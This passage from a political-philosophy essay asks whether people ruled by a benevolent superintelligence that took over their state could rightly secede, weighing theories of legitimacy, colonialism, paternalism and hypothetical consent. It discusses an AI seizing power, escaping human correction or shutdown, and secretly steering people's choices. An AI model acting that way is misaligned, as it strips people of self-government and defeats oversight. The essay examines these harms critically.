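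### Rost's six tests

Pettit's theory assumes that rulers are roughly as clever as the people they rule. Rost asks how it and several other theories of good government hold up when the ruler is a superintelligence. To give such rule its best chance, Rost imagines a system with one narrow job, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost then tests this arrangement against six conditions, each necessary for it to be acceptable.

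| Test | What goes wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People may be unable to follow the reasons for decisions | New theory |
| Non-domination | The gap in ability gives the system power that people cannot control | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving to lower levels what they can do themselves) | Success in one area invites people to hand over others | Better institutional design |
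| Resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutional design |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge the system's explanations or be sure of enforcing sanctions | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown) | The system may be able to evade any control | Technical progress |

Rost calls the failures on legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, because they arise however people build the system.

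The legitimacy test requires rulers to give reasons that citizens can assess. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. A superintelligence may govern well because it can think in ways that people cannot, and it would lose that advantage if it kept to reasoning they could follow. Rost concedes that if the obstacle turns out to be a lack of tools, the failure to meet the test is an engineering problem.

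Republican theorists usually propose to end domination by reforming an institution, for example by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. When the domination comes from a gap in ability between a system and the people it rules, these reforms leave the gap in place. A legal power to override the system gives people little protection if the system could stop them from using it.

Rost argues that accountability, legitimacy and non-domination are safeguards that normally make up for one another's weaknesses. A central bank may explain itself badly, for example, but legislators can still see whether it has met its inflation target, and they can replace its leaders. With a superintelligence, all three safeguards depend on people being able to evaluate what it does, so they would fail together if people lost that ability.

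The islanders' ruler is much less restrained than the system that fails these tests. It governs everything, no human institution can overrule it, and its mandate never comes up for renewal. But Rost's tests assess whether an arrangement is acceptable, and an arrangement can be unacceptable without being a grave injustice. Critics of the European Commission complain that voters cannot effectively contest what it does, which is a reason to reform the European Union but hardly a ground for unilateral secession. Nor does Rost show that a superintelligence must always dominate people. Rost concludes that existing theories were not designed for a ruler so much abler than its subjects, and that a new theory might show how people could control one.

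*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) gives a practical reason for letting people take part. It argues that institutions can coordinate people only while people accept them, and that people with no real part in decisions come to resist, evade or withdraw. Even a ruler that cared only about results would have to worry about this. But resistance would show only that people were discontented, and discontent alone is not a grievance.

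### Does the wrong reach Buchanan's threshold?

Buchanan does not list the absence of democracy as a ground for secession. But he argues in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) that a government needs democratic authorization wherever people have the institutions to give it.

Buchanan begins with less demanding conditions. He holds that a government is morally justified in exercising power if it does a credible job of protecting everyone's basic human rights, respects those rights in doing so, and did not gain power by wrongly deposing a legitimate government. He does not require consent, because no state has, or is ever likely to get, the consent of everyone it governs. He derives these conditions from a duty he thinks everyone has to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their rights.

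If people are equals, why should some of them make laws for the rest? Buchanan argues that laws protecting everybody's rights are not enough to satisfy equality, because a commitment to equality should also show in how people make the laws. Where people can choose their government democratically, he concludes, only a democratic government is legitimate. The people of the island and the mainland could presumably organise an election, so by this standard their ruler is not legitimate.

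Buchanan acknowledges that his argument needs one of two assumptions. The first is that democracy can produce laws that show equal regard for everyone's basic interests, so people lose nothing important by having a say. The second is that having a say matters so much that people should have it even if those interests suffer. He relies on the first and considers the second harder to defend.

A superintelligence makes this choice harder to defend. If it prevents several hundred deaths a year that the islanders' own government would have failed to prevent, then having a say means more people die, and Buchanan may need the assumption he would rather avoid. But his preferred assumption requires only that a democracy can protect basic interests properly, even if another ruler would protect them better. A democracy of two million people with good hospitals and expert advice could probably do that.

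His argument from equality is also harder to apply to the superintelligence. He asks why some people should have power over others, but under the superintelligence no person has more power than any other. Its rule may therefore offend equality less than rule by a human elite does. Pettit's objection still applies, because a master who treats all his slaves alike still has power over them.

Even if the ruler lacks legitimacy, the islanders do not automatically have a right to secede, because secession has to be the last resort. No one in the state has a vote, and the obvious remedy is to give everyone one. If the absence of democracy were enough to justify secession, every region of every autocracy could secede, however mild its government, and Buchanan's list of grounds would be much longer. His argument about legitimacy therefore supports democratic reform. It would support secession only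 if he also treated a persistent refusal to allow democracy as a grave injustice.

The political philosopher John Rawls would call this state a benevolent absolutism, his term in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) for a society that honours human rights but denies its members a meaningful role in political decisions. He does not count such a society as well-ordered, so it lacks full standing among other societies, but he distinguishes it from outlaw states, which refuse to follow reasonable rules of international conduct. He also does not think it must become a democracy to gain full standing. His imaginary Muslim country, Kazanistan, is not liberal, but it respects human rights and consults its people through an established hierarchy, and he thinks democracies should accept it as a member in good standing of international society. On Rawls's view, then, the ruler has a reason to start consulting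 the islanders, but they have no ground for secession.

Joshua Cohen, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?*, denies that there is one. He believes that justice requires democracy, but that human rights are a smaller set of especially urgent claims, which secure what people need to count as members of a political society. People from different religious and moral traditions must also be able to reasonably accept these claims. The case for democracy depends on seeing all citizens as equals, and Cohen thinks some traditions can recognise membership and many rights without sharing that idea.

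Membership does require collective self-determination, in his view, and he sets three conditions for it:

1. Binding decisions come from, and answer to, a political process that represents the varied interests and opinions of those who have to obey.
2. Everyone has a right to dissent from these decisions and to appeal against them.
3. The government normally explains its decisions in public, on the basis of the common good.

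A country could meet these conditions while having an official religion, reserving public office for believers and holding no competitive elections. The superintelligence does not meet them. No process represents the islanders or holds the ruler to account. They may dissent without being jailed, but they can appeal only to the ruler. It could publish explanations, but the islanders might not be able to follow them. Cohen adds that a society treats someone as a member only if it considers that person's good both in what it decides and in how it decides. The superintelligence carefully considers the islanders' good in what it decides, but it gives them no part in making the decisions.

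Although Cohen denies a human right to democracy, he gives the islanders a better case for secession than Buchanan or Rawls does. By his account, their exclusion violates the human rights of two million people for as long as it lasts. But remedial theories require a violation of *basic* rights, and Cohen's human rights include education and work, so violating one of them is not always grave enough to justify secession. Cohen himself thinks such violations justify outside criticism, but sanctions or intervention only in extreme cases. The ruler could also end the violation without letting the island secede, by accepting a representative council with power to hold it to account and an independent body to hear appeals. The islanders would have to press for these reforms first, and could claim a right to leave only if the ruler persistently refused.

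### Annexation and benign foreign rule

Unjust annexation is already on Buchanan's list, and it counts as a grievance however well the new ruler governs. The Baltic republics are the standard case because the main facts are clear. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were independent states with recognised borders when the Soviet Union seized them in 1940. The United States and many other countries never accepted the seizure as lawful, and in 1991 some people still remembered independence. Brilmayer's objection did not apply to the Baltic peoples, because they were recovering states they had lost.

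But Soviet rule included the deportation of tens of thousands of people, so the Baltic case cannot show whether annexation by a kind ruler would be a grave wrong. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), argue that a state would wrong a legitimate neighbour by forcibly annexing it even if it then respected everyone's individual rights. They explain the wrong as a kind of disrespect. People who have shown that they can run a decent state are entitled to keep running it, and an annexing power disregards that achievement.

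Anna Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) compares three theories of why colonial powers had to leave. Instrumentalists say they governed unjustly. Democratic theorists say they gave their subjects no democratic representation. Stilz prefers an associative theory, according to which colonised peoples could not see the institutions that governed them as their own.

A well-governed occupation is a hard case for the instrumentalist. After 1945 the western Allies ruled their part of Germany far more justly than the regime they had defeated. If just government were all that mattered, they could rightly have kept it for good. A democratic theorist can object that the Germans needed a vote, but the United States could have annexed its zone and let the inhabitants vote in American elections. On Stilz's theory, this would still be wrong if the Germans did not want to belong to that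 larger political community. In an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she rejects the view that just institutions are enough to give a state the right to govern a people. She holds that the people should also be able to accept those institutions as appropriate, so that the state is not alien to them, though they may still disagree about ordinary politics.

Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates and maintains a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. She does not have to assume that every nation deserves a state or that the colonised had prior rights to the territory.

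On Altman and Wellman's account, the superintelligence cannot excuse the takeover by governing better, because the old state only had to govern adequately to be entitled to continue. Estonians could reclaim Estonia because it had been sovereign. The island never had been, so the entitlement belonged to the citizens of the whole state. Islanders and mainlanders would have to reclaim their old state together, with the island still part of it and the charter in force. On this reasoning, the island could leave only if they could not restore the old state, perhaps because the mainlanders preferred the new ruler.

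Margaret Moore's theory of territory may give the islanders their own claim to govern themselves. She thinks a group can be a people without having had a state if its members share a political identity, have a history of cooperation, are able and willing to govern a distinct territory, and live there justly. The islanders plausibly qualify, since they have run their own schools and local law under the charter. Other considerations, such as the risk of war, could still outweigh their claim.

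By Ypi's standard, the superintelligence imposed an association on the islanders and gives them no equal part in running it, but it gives the mainlanders no part either. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses an objection by Laura Valentini, who asks whether Ypi thinks colonialism wrongs individuals or a people as a collective. If it wrongs individuals, every mainlander has the same complaint as every islander, and the ruler could answer it by giving them all a share in government without changing borders. If it wrongs a collective, the islanders must have been able to act as a collective before the takeover, and the charter is good evidence that they could.

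Stilz gives the islanders their best case, as long as they really cannot see the government as theirs. She concludes that persistently alienated groups have an interest in redrawing political boundaries, which might also support autonomy for indigenous peoples or greater independence for Scotland or Quebec. She still expects a minority to show an injustice before it secedes, but if colonial rule was unjust because it imposed an alien government, the takeover of the island may qualify. A weakness of her theory is that it depends so heavily on what people can accept. A superintelligence that persuaded the islanders to love it would have ended their alienation, but it is hard to believe that this would give it the right to rule them.

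Buchanan and Ritwik Agrawal argue that the fundamental wrong of colonialism is that it denies autonomy to the colonised. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) replies that this does not answer the question Ypi, Stilz and Massimo Renzo were asking, which is what makes colonialism wrong as such, and that some plainly wrongful colonialism does not fit the account. But if denying people autonomy is as serious as Buchanan and Agrawal suggest, Buchanan can hardly dismiss the takeover as harmless because the ruler is kind. He could still say that most denials of autonomy call for self-government within the state rather than secession.

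### Emergencies, nonhuman rulers and old wrongs

The superintelligence may have taken over because the old state was collapsing into famine or civil war. Buchanan holds that where a state has disintegrated and people have no democratic means of choosing a government, one that meets minimal standards of justice may rule without their authorization. Such a government is also not a usurper if there was no legitimate government left to depose. But part of the reason for accepting it is that people need some order before they can build democratic institutions. Once they can choose a government, this one needs their authorization like any other.

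The Roman Republic limited its emergency rulers, called dictators, to six months in office and charged them with preserving the constitution. In 458 BC, as Rost recounts, Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost notes that a dictator also had reason to fear for his reputation and political future if he stayed too long, whereas a superintelligence might have nothing to fear. If the islanders' ruler stayed on after the crisis, the crisis no longer justifies its rule.

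A defender might reply that the danger is permanent, because only a superintelligence can protect people from something like engineered plagues. That would justify leaving it in charge of preventing plagues, but not of the island's taxes and roads. Stilz argues in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) that people may reject an alien state's coercion unless that coercion is necessary to secure basic justice for others. The mainlanders may need the islanders to cooperate against a plague, but they do not need the superintelligence to govern everything else on the island.

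The defender can also point out that no foreign people rules the island. No settlers have taken the land, no distant country profits from it, and islanders and mainlanders have the same status. This removes part of what made colonialism so bad, including the contempt of one people for another. It matters most to theories that say colonialism is wrong because of inequality between people. It matters much less to Renzo, who thinks colonialism violates a people's self-determining agency. A people can lose control of its affairs to a machine as completely as to an empire. The absence of a ruling people also doesn't answer Stilz's complaint about alien power. It is a poor defence even for human rulers, since the East India Company's rule in Bengal was colonial although the Company was a corporation.

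The passage of time is a better defence of the superintelligence's rule. Kant thought that once a revolution has succeeded, subjects must obey the new regime, even if it began unlawfully. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that changed circumstances can supersede an old injustice, so that what began as a wrongful taking may eventually become just. *Colonialism, injustices of the past, and the hole in Nine* describes a related problem for Cara Nine, who hoped to rule out settler colonialism by giving moral weight to existing political associations. Many of today's associations exist because of settler colonialism, so valuing them can look like approving of how they began. After fifty years, the superintelligence's state would also be an existing association, and many islanders would have known no other.

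But time usually weakens an old claim because innocent people have built their lives on the result. Returning a colony's farmland may mean evicting the settlers' grandchildren, who stole nothing, whereas nobody would have to move if the superintelligence gave up power. Ypi also objects to upholding an unequal association as well as to creating one, and the superintelligence keeps excluding the islanders from government. As the takeover recedes into the past, their complaint depends more on this continuing exclusion. The superintelligence could end the exclusion by giving them a government they control, without letting the island leave the state.

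## The case that it depends on which wishes are overridden

Most countries make drivers wear seat belts, and hardly anyone thinks that such a law gives a region grounds to break away. A government that chose everyone's religion, even out of kindness, would give much stronger grounds. Someone who takes both judgments seriously will probably reject the two answers considered so far. On this middle view, most paternalism is a minor wrong or no wrong at all, but some of it violates basic rights, and such a violation can justify secession whatever the ruler's motive. It is difficult to say which kinds of paternalism violate basic rights, and why.

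### Correcting a belief, forbidding a risk, replacing an end

A friend who snatches away poison that a diner has mistaken for salt only corrects a false belief. A ban on deep diving goes further, because it overrules an informed choice. A government goes further still if it replaces a person's goal with another, for example by sending a young woman to engineering school because she would be happier there than in the convent she has chosen.

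John Stuart Mill thought that a government could correct a competent adult's false belief but should almost never go further for that adult's own good. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, finds two arguments for this in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). One is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any official, so officials who interfere will usually get it wrong. Most of this argument doesn't apply to a benevolent superintelligence, which is by stipulation usually right. Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, tries to save a small part of it. If a man finds peace in collecting stamps or counting blades of grass, and the hobby neither harms him nor takes over his life, Sládeček thinks the man's own judgment of it should stand.

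Mill's other argument is that people develop judgment, like muscles, by using it, and that they can't use it without the freedom to make foolish choices. This applies to a superintelligence as much as to a minister, since neither can exercise judgment on someone else's behalf. But people could get plenty of practice without deep diving. Feinberg thinks Mill showed that people always lose something when others decide for them, but not that the loss is always greater than the harm prevented. Mill made an exception for people who would sell themselves into slavery, and there might be many more exceptions under a ruler that was usually right.

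Feinberg therefore bases his view on a person's right to decide rather than on results. He thinks this right takes priority over the person's good, much as a nation's sovereignty does not depend on how well it governs itself. He argues that people who have made a plain mistake of fact would welcome correction, but people who have weighed a risk by their own values would not. Even those who later regret a choice may be glad that nobody stopped them.

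A foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, although less seriously than a squadron of jets over its capital. If personal sovereignty works the same way, even a seat-belt law violates it, which is awkward for liberals who accept such laws. Feinberg suggests that they should draw the boundary of sovereignty more narrowly, so that it absolutely protects only what he calls critical life-decisions. These include what to study, what career to follow, whether and whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children.

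Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) is the best-known attack on hard paternalism, which overrides even choices that people make knowingly and freely. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg protects a choice only if it is voluntary enough, and that the standard rises as the possible harm becomes greater and harder to reverse. A choice can fall short because the person is under threat, has the facts wrong, is too upset to think clearly, reasons badly or has barely thought about it. A ruler could therefore question a diver much more closely than someone buying a hat, but it could not justify a ban by predicting that divers would be grateful at sixty. Young people may know that older smokers tend to regret having started, but on Feinberg's view the choice still belongs to the young.

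Arneson thinks the absolute version of this view is fanatical. He argues that every right protects an interest, and that some infringements barely affect it. Stealing a spare shirt button violates a property right but does almost no damage. Likewise, a seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice are both paternalistic, but the theocracy does far more to stop people from running their own lives. Arneson thinks the state should interfere when the interference is slight and the benefit to the person is huge. For example, he would keep a law requiring hikers to wear bright red in hunting season, even if every hiker who objected knew the danger and carried insurance.

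But Arneson also says that people who are ordered about and forced into lives chosen by others will not have good lives. So he and Feinberg disagree about red jackets but largely agree about theocracy, although Feinberg appeals to a right and Arneson to a person's good. A defender of the middle answer can build on that agreement without settling the dispute about jackets.

### Quong on treating adults as incompetent

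In *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Quong instead argues that paternalism is wrong because paternalists act on a low opinion of someone's ability to pursue their own interests, and so demean that person's status as a free and equal citizen. He accepts that a policy's benefits can outweigh this wrong. *Paternalism at a Distance* (Turner 2024) distinguishes the complaint that paternalists place their own judgment above the other person's from the complaint that they simply treat the other person as incapable.

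A superintelligence would presumably be correct that the islanders' judgment is poor, at least compared with its own. Turner denies that acting on a well-founded belief about people's abilities demeans them, because equal moral status does not imply equal ability. Making a mistake also does not mean that someone lacks the ability to choose well. However, Turner thinks paternalism can damage people's social status, because neighbours may look down on those whom the law treats as fools. A ruler that applied one standard to everybody would do less of this damage than a human elite policing the habits of the poor.

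Turner thinks that general laws have an advantage over paternalism between friends, since legislators act at a distance and do not single anyone out. A superintelligence might lose this advantage. If it knew every islander intimately, it could let one brother dive and forbid the other, and the whole village would know what it thought of each brother.

Quong's account helps to explain why people resent even harmless interference, but it is much less useful for identifying grave injustices. Sládeček objects that it would count against ordinary policies that address people's predictable neglect of their own well-being. A ruler may also have equally little faith in people's judgment about seat belts and about marriage, though people lose more when the ruler overrides their wishes about marriage.

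### Griffin on what human rights protect

James Griffin offers a way to measure that loss. In *On Human Rights* (2008), he argues that human life is distinctive because people form pictures of a good life and try to realise them. He calls this capacity normative agency and says that human rights protect it. Normative agency has three parts. Autonomy means choosing one's own path without someone else dominating or controlling the choice. Minimum provision means having enough education, information and resources to make a real choice and act on it. Liberty means that others do not forcibly stop people from pursuing what they see as a worthwhile life.

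On Griffin's theory, a ruler that bans one sport leaves nearly everyone able to choose and pursue a good life, but a ruler that assigns careers, spouses and creeds does not, however well it assigns them. The islanders have more than the minimum provision, but agency also requires autonomy and liberty, so better hospitals cannot make up for missing autonomy. Someone could read Griffin's remark about domination as condemning any ruler with uncontrolled power, which would revive the complaint about having no say in how one is ruled. A defender of the middle answer has to read the remark more narrowly, as condemning only the actual control of people's choices.

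Griffin's list of rights is much shorter than those in common use, according to *Griffin on Human Rights*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of a volume of essays on his work. One contributor, Carl Wellman, asks why anyone should accept personhood as the foundation of human rights, and others ask why agency deserves a privileged place. David Miller, in *Personhood versus Human Needs as Grounds for Human Rights*, complains that Griffin's idea of agency is narrowly liberal.

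That complaint matters on an island with its own religion. Quong points out that some people reasonably prefer a monastery or an authoritarian community to a life of independent choice. If the islanders' religion teaches obedience, anyone who defends their temple in the name of autonomy is relying on a value the islanders may not share. Griffin could answer that a woman who enters a convent is choosing her path. That answer is convincing in the case of a convert, but less so in the case of someone who was born into a faith and has never considered leaving it.

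Other lists of basic rights do not mention autonomy as such. Miller bases rights on what people need to take part, at a minimally decent level, in activities that recur across human societies. Work, family life and worship are plausible examples. The ruler might meet these needs by matching people to jobs and spouses that suited them, unless a decent marriage has to be one that the couple chose.

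Rawls's list of human rights in *The Law of Peoples* is short but more definite. It includes life, with subsistence and security; freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation; enough liberty of conscience to secure freedom of religion and thought; personal property; and equal treatment under the law. A ruler that assigned jobs and beliefs would violate these rights, so Rawls could object to it without appealing to autonomy. Arranged marriages are not on the list, although some might amount to servitude.

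Even the strict version of the remedial theory leaves open which human rights are basic. The most restrictive list would protect people only from bodily harms such as killing and torture, so a ruler that never physically hurt anyone could not violate basic rights through paternalism. But the theory does not imply this list, so anyone who wants to rule out paternalism as a grievance needs a separate argument that freedom of belief is not a basic right.

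### Four questions

These disagreements still leave enough common ground for a practical test. To judge how serious an interference is, one can ask:

1. Which interest does the ruler override? Religion, marriage and work matter more than hats because people build their lives around them. Feinberg's critical decisions, Griffin's agency and Rawls's list overlap here, though not completely.
2. How much of life does the interference cover? This is the difference between Arneson's seat belt and his theocracy.
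3. How long does it last? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism suggests that people who know they are prone to depression might agree to short interventions against suicide, to find out whether they are ill and to treat them. Few would agree to lifelong confinement for the same purpose.
4. Can people contest it or opt out? A worker whose employer enrols her in a pension plan can leave by filling in a form. An opt-out that cost her all medical care would hardly deserve the name.

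Adding up the answers would be a mistake, since an interference can be serious either because it harms a critical interest or because it covers most of life. A ban on prayer may affect only an hour of a believer's week and still be grave, because of the interest at stake. Rules about food, dress and bedtime may each be trivial but grave together, because they control so much of the day. Duration and escape matter separately. Remedial theorists require an injustice to persist and secession to be the last resort, so a brief interference, or one that people could end by claiming an exemption, does not justify secession even if it is serious while it lasts. They also require violations on a large scale, which excludes most wrongs to a handful of people.

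### The diving ban at three strengths

Suppose first that the ruler only warns and delays. It tells would-be divers how many people die each year, asks whether they understand, and makes them wait a week. Feinberg can accept this as a way of checking that the choice is voluntary enough, and nobody's basic rights are at risk unless the ruler keeps renewing the delay, which would amount to a ban.

The diving ban itself, act (a) in the island example, stops even people who have passed every check. On Feinberg's view, it wrongs them. He allowed governments to discourage smoking through taxes because he thought criminal punishment was a different and harsher kind of coercion, so by his reasoning the ruler could have taxed diving instead. Arneson's verdict would depend on how many lives the ban saves and what divers lose by it. On Griffin's theory, the ban leaves people's agency intact, except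 perhaps that of the few who have built their lives around the sport.

In the strongest form of paternalism, a superintelligent ruler assigns occupations, approves marriages and decides which doctrines people may profess, for life and without appeal. Suppose it also chooses well, so that the marriages are happy and the work suits the workers.

| What basic rights protect | Warning and delay | Ban on deep diving | Management of work, family and belief |
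|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg's personal sovereignty | No violation | Violation, but of one activity | Grave violation |
| Griffin's normative agency | No violation | None for most people | Grave violation |
| Miller's human needs | No violation | No violation | Grave if decent work or family life has to be chosen |
| Rawls's short list | No violation | No violation | Grave for work and belief, less clear for family |
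| Bodily security alone | No violation | No violation | No violation |

Only the list limited to bodily security lets the ruler manage everything without violating any basic right. That is a strong reason to doubt the list, because slaves whose owners never beat or starved them would have no complaint under it either. None of these views makes the diving ban a ground for secession by itself. The islanders would have to show that it is part of something larger.

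### Small interferences that add up

Suppose the ruler goes on to ban motorcycling, mountaineering, smoking, fatty food and several hundred other things. Quong suspects that even liberals who prize autonomy could end up allowing bans this broad. As Sládeček reports his argument, these liberals let the state protect people's capacity for autonomous choice, but hard drugs, saturated fat and mountaineering can all damage that capacity, so it is unclear where the protection should stop.

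Arneson's method makes this worse if a ruler applies it to one ban at a time. Each ban might burden the islanders only a little and save several lives, so a ruler that was usually right could justify a thousand bans in succession and end up managing people as closely as a theocracy would. Such close management would be the most important harm, but it would not appear in any of the thousand calculations because no single ban causes it. To apply the method properly, a ruler would have to weigh all the bans together.

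Which options the bans remove, and whether the losses fall in the same part of life, matter more than the number of bans. Modern states already enforce thousands of rules about wiring, medicines and building materials, and nobody has less control over the course of their life because shops may not sell kettles with bare wires.

A model in *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) makes this clearer. It is meant to distinguish AI systems that assist people from those that deceive, dominate or wrongly patronise them. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. A person has resources *x* and personal characteristics *c*, and lives in social conditions *s*. The person uses the resources in some way *f*, and what they then manage to do and be is *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Their freedom,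 *Q*, is the set of every *b* they could reach by choosing different resources and different uses of them.

Every ban removes something from *Q*. London and Heidari also hold that people have a claim to function above a minimum level in each of several distinct areas of life, and that no single scale can measure all of them, so better health need not compensate for a loss elsewhere. On this model, ten thousand scattered bans might do no serious damage, while twenty could be grave if together they left people no decent way to work or worship. There may be no particular ban at which the damage becomes grave, but that is no reason to deny the difference. Feinberg remarks of another blurred boundary that twilight is no reason to deny the difference between night and day.

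Secessionists have argued from accumulated grievances before. The Declaration of Independence conceded that governments should not be changed for "light and transient causes," but cited "a long train of abuses and usurpations" with a common purpose. The superintelligence's bans also have a common purpose, the islanders' good, which gives the islanders reason to expect more bans. But the colonists inferred a plan to impose despotism, and the islanders can't infer bad intentions from a ruler that has none. They would have to argue from the bans' effect alone, by showing that the bans had left them almost no choice in some important area and that the ruler would neither repeal the bans nor grant exemptions.

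People could also lose control of their lives without any bans. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do a wide range of human tasks by itself, that acts in humanity's best interests and still ends human autonomy. People hand over one decision after another, from what to eat to which job to take, because the machine decides better. They get worse at deciding for themselves because they stop practising, and institutions come to favour the machine's decisions over human ones. Krook compares this to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes charge of someone who cannot make decisions in their own interest. People can then either decide for themselves and do worse, or submit to the machine's decisions.

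Krook thinks nothing could compensate for this loss, and compares the people in this future to the "happy slaves" whose supposed contentment American slaveholders used to defend slavery. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because slaves had not handed over their freedom. Feinberg thinks that competent adults may give up a great deal of freedom if they do so voluntarily and with full information. But a man who lets a machine choose his dinner has not agreed to lose the ability to choose a career, and his grandchildren have not agreed to anything. Krook's scenario is a forecast that rests on several assumptions about people and institutions. If it came true on the island, people would have a grievance against the ruler only if the ruler had encouraged their dependence or refused to give decisions back. Their loss of skill would also make the fourth question harder to answer, since a right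 to contest decisions is of little use to people who can no longer form their own views.

### Steering without forbidding

The ruler could also leave diving legal and arrange matters so that few people dived. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call such methods nudges. A nudge predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. The Stanford entry on paternalism gives examples such as a school cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, and a highway authority that paints lane lines closer together on a sharp bend so that drivers overestimate their speed and slow down. Thaler and Sunstein argue that nudges preserve freedom of choice and serve ends that people already have. They add that some influence is unavoidable, since any arrangement of the food makes some choices more likely.

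Sunstein's category is so broad that it includes both printed warnings and subliminal messages. A warning gives people a reason they can reject, while the painted lines work by creating an illusion. Some philosophers think paternalism is essentially influence that bypasses people's reasoning, and on that view the illusion interferes with the driver even though he remains free to speed. Since Dworkin counts lying as interference, it would be odd to exempt a ruler that made the sea look rougher than it was.

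The defence that every option stays open also becomes weaker as the ruler becomes more skilful. A cafeteria manager can change what some pupils eat, but a pupil who really wants chips can still take them. A superintelligence that knew every islander might arrange their surroundings so well that nobody ever dived, even though diving was legal. Feinberg distinguishes freedom to act from freedom to choose. When an alcoholic is offered another drink, nothing outside him prevents him from refusing, but he accepts it against his own wishes. Feinberg thinks that manipulating people without their consent to close off choices in this way is the most obviously impermissible kind of behaviour control. He objects even to manipulation that would give people more freedom later, because they have a right to govern themselves in the meantime.

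Honest persuasion is harder to judge. A ruler that presents true reasons respects people's ability to think, but a superintelligence might be so persuasive that hardly anyone could disagree. One test of whether people are still deciding for themselves is whether they know it is trying to persuade them, can hear the opposing case and have time to change their minds. The ruler might post a notice at the harbour explaining that it had arranged the boat timetable to discourage diving. If the islanders read the notice and stayed ashore, they would have little to complain about. If the arrangement worked only because nobody knew of it, they could neither contest it nor opt out.

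Secret steering of that kind, applied to careers, marriages and beliefs for a lifetime, would fail all four questions as badly as open commands. Griffin would have reason to call it a grave violation, since someone else would control the course of every life on the island. It would also create a problem for remedial theorists, who expect a group to seek redress before it secedes. People who did not know they were being steered would have a grievance but no discontent, so they would never ask for redress.

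## Do a people's idealized values count as their consent?

The ruler might answer all the islanders' complaints by arguing that they have in effect consented to everything it has done, because they would agree to it after full reflection. Consent can make acceptable what would otherwise be a wrong. For example, a boxer who agrees to a match can't complain that his opponent hit him. If this defence worked, the islanders would have no grievance, which would settle the argument about secession.

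### Agreement that nobody gave

Emergency doctors already rely on something like idealized consent. If a woman arrives unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion, they give her one without the consent they would normally need, because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. The philosopher David Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), argues that what she would have said matters morally, and he defends this against two objections.

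One objection is that consent is something a person does, and this patient hasn't done it, even if she would have in other circumstances. The other objection is that her hypothetical agreement adds nothing to the justification. She would have agreed because she wants to live, see her family and finish her work, and those reasons seem enough to justify the transfusion on their own.

Enoch answers the second objection with a comparison from science. Substances with different physical structures can all be soluble in water. A biologist may explain something better by pointing to a substance's solubility than by describing its particular structure, since any soluble substance would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have agreed from fear of death, duty to her family or blind trust in doctors. The doctor doesn't need to know which, because it is enough that she would have agreed.

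This answer is much weaker when a ruler appeals to what people would accept if they were rational. Enoch notes that asking what rational people would accept may already be asking which reasons are good, in which case the imagined agreement really does add nothing. A ruler that tells the islanders they would accept the school closures if they were wise may only be telling them that closing the schools is wise.

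Enoch's answer to the first objection depends on why consent matters in a given case. He compares two more unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids it, and the other is a man terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man. He is less sure about the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is more troubling. She identifies with her refusal, whereas the man probably wishes he could be rid of his fear. Enoch adds that this difference remains even if full rationality would have led her to give up her faith.

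Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent protects the commitments people live by, which counts against the islanders' ruler. The islanders' religion is much more like the Christian Scientist's faith than like a fear of needles. The ruler may be right that they would abandon it after fifty years of study, but they still live by it now.

He also separates two things people want when they ask for autonomy. They want to live by their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and to make certain decisions themselves, which he calls sovereignty. He illustrates sovereignty with a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. The father has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his dinner, and if he insists, she should pass it. It doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions, because he has already decided.

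Hypothetical agreement can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but never the concern for sovereignty. Enoch is especially confident that people care about sovereignty in politics. He grants that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in a regime's favour, but a dictatorship that did so would still be a dictatorship. He calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

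A defender of the superintelligence could argue that the islanders are like the unconscious woman in the emergency room. They cannot understand what they would think after centuries of reflection, just as she cannot hear a question. In another of Enoch's cases, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back until an interpreter arrives. No interpreter could help at what Yudkowsky calls long distance, where people find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. But the islanders have already decided whether to keep their schools, while the woman has made no decision for the doctor to override.

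### Coercion in the name of a real self

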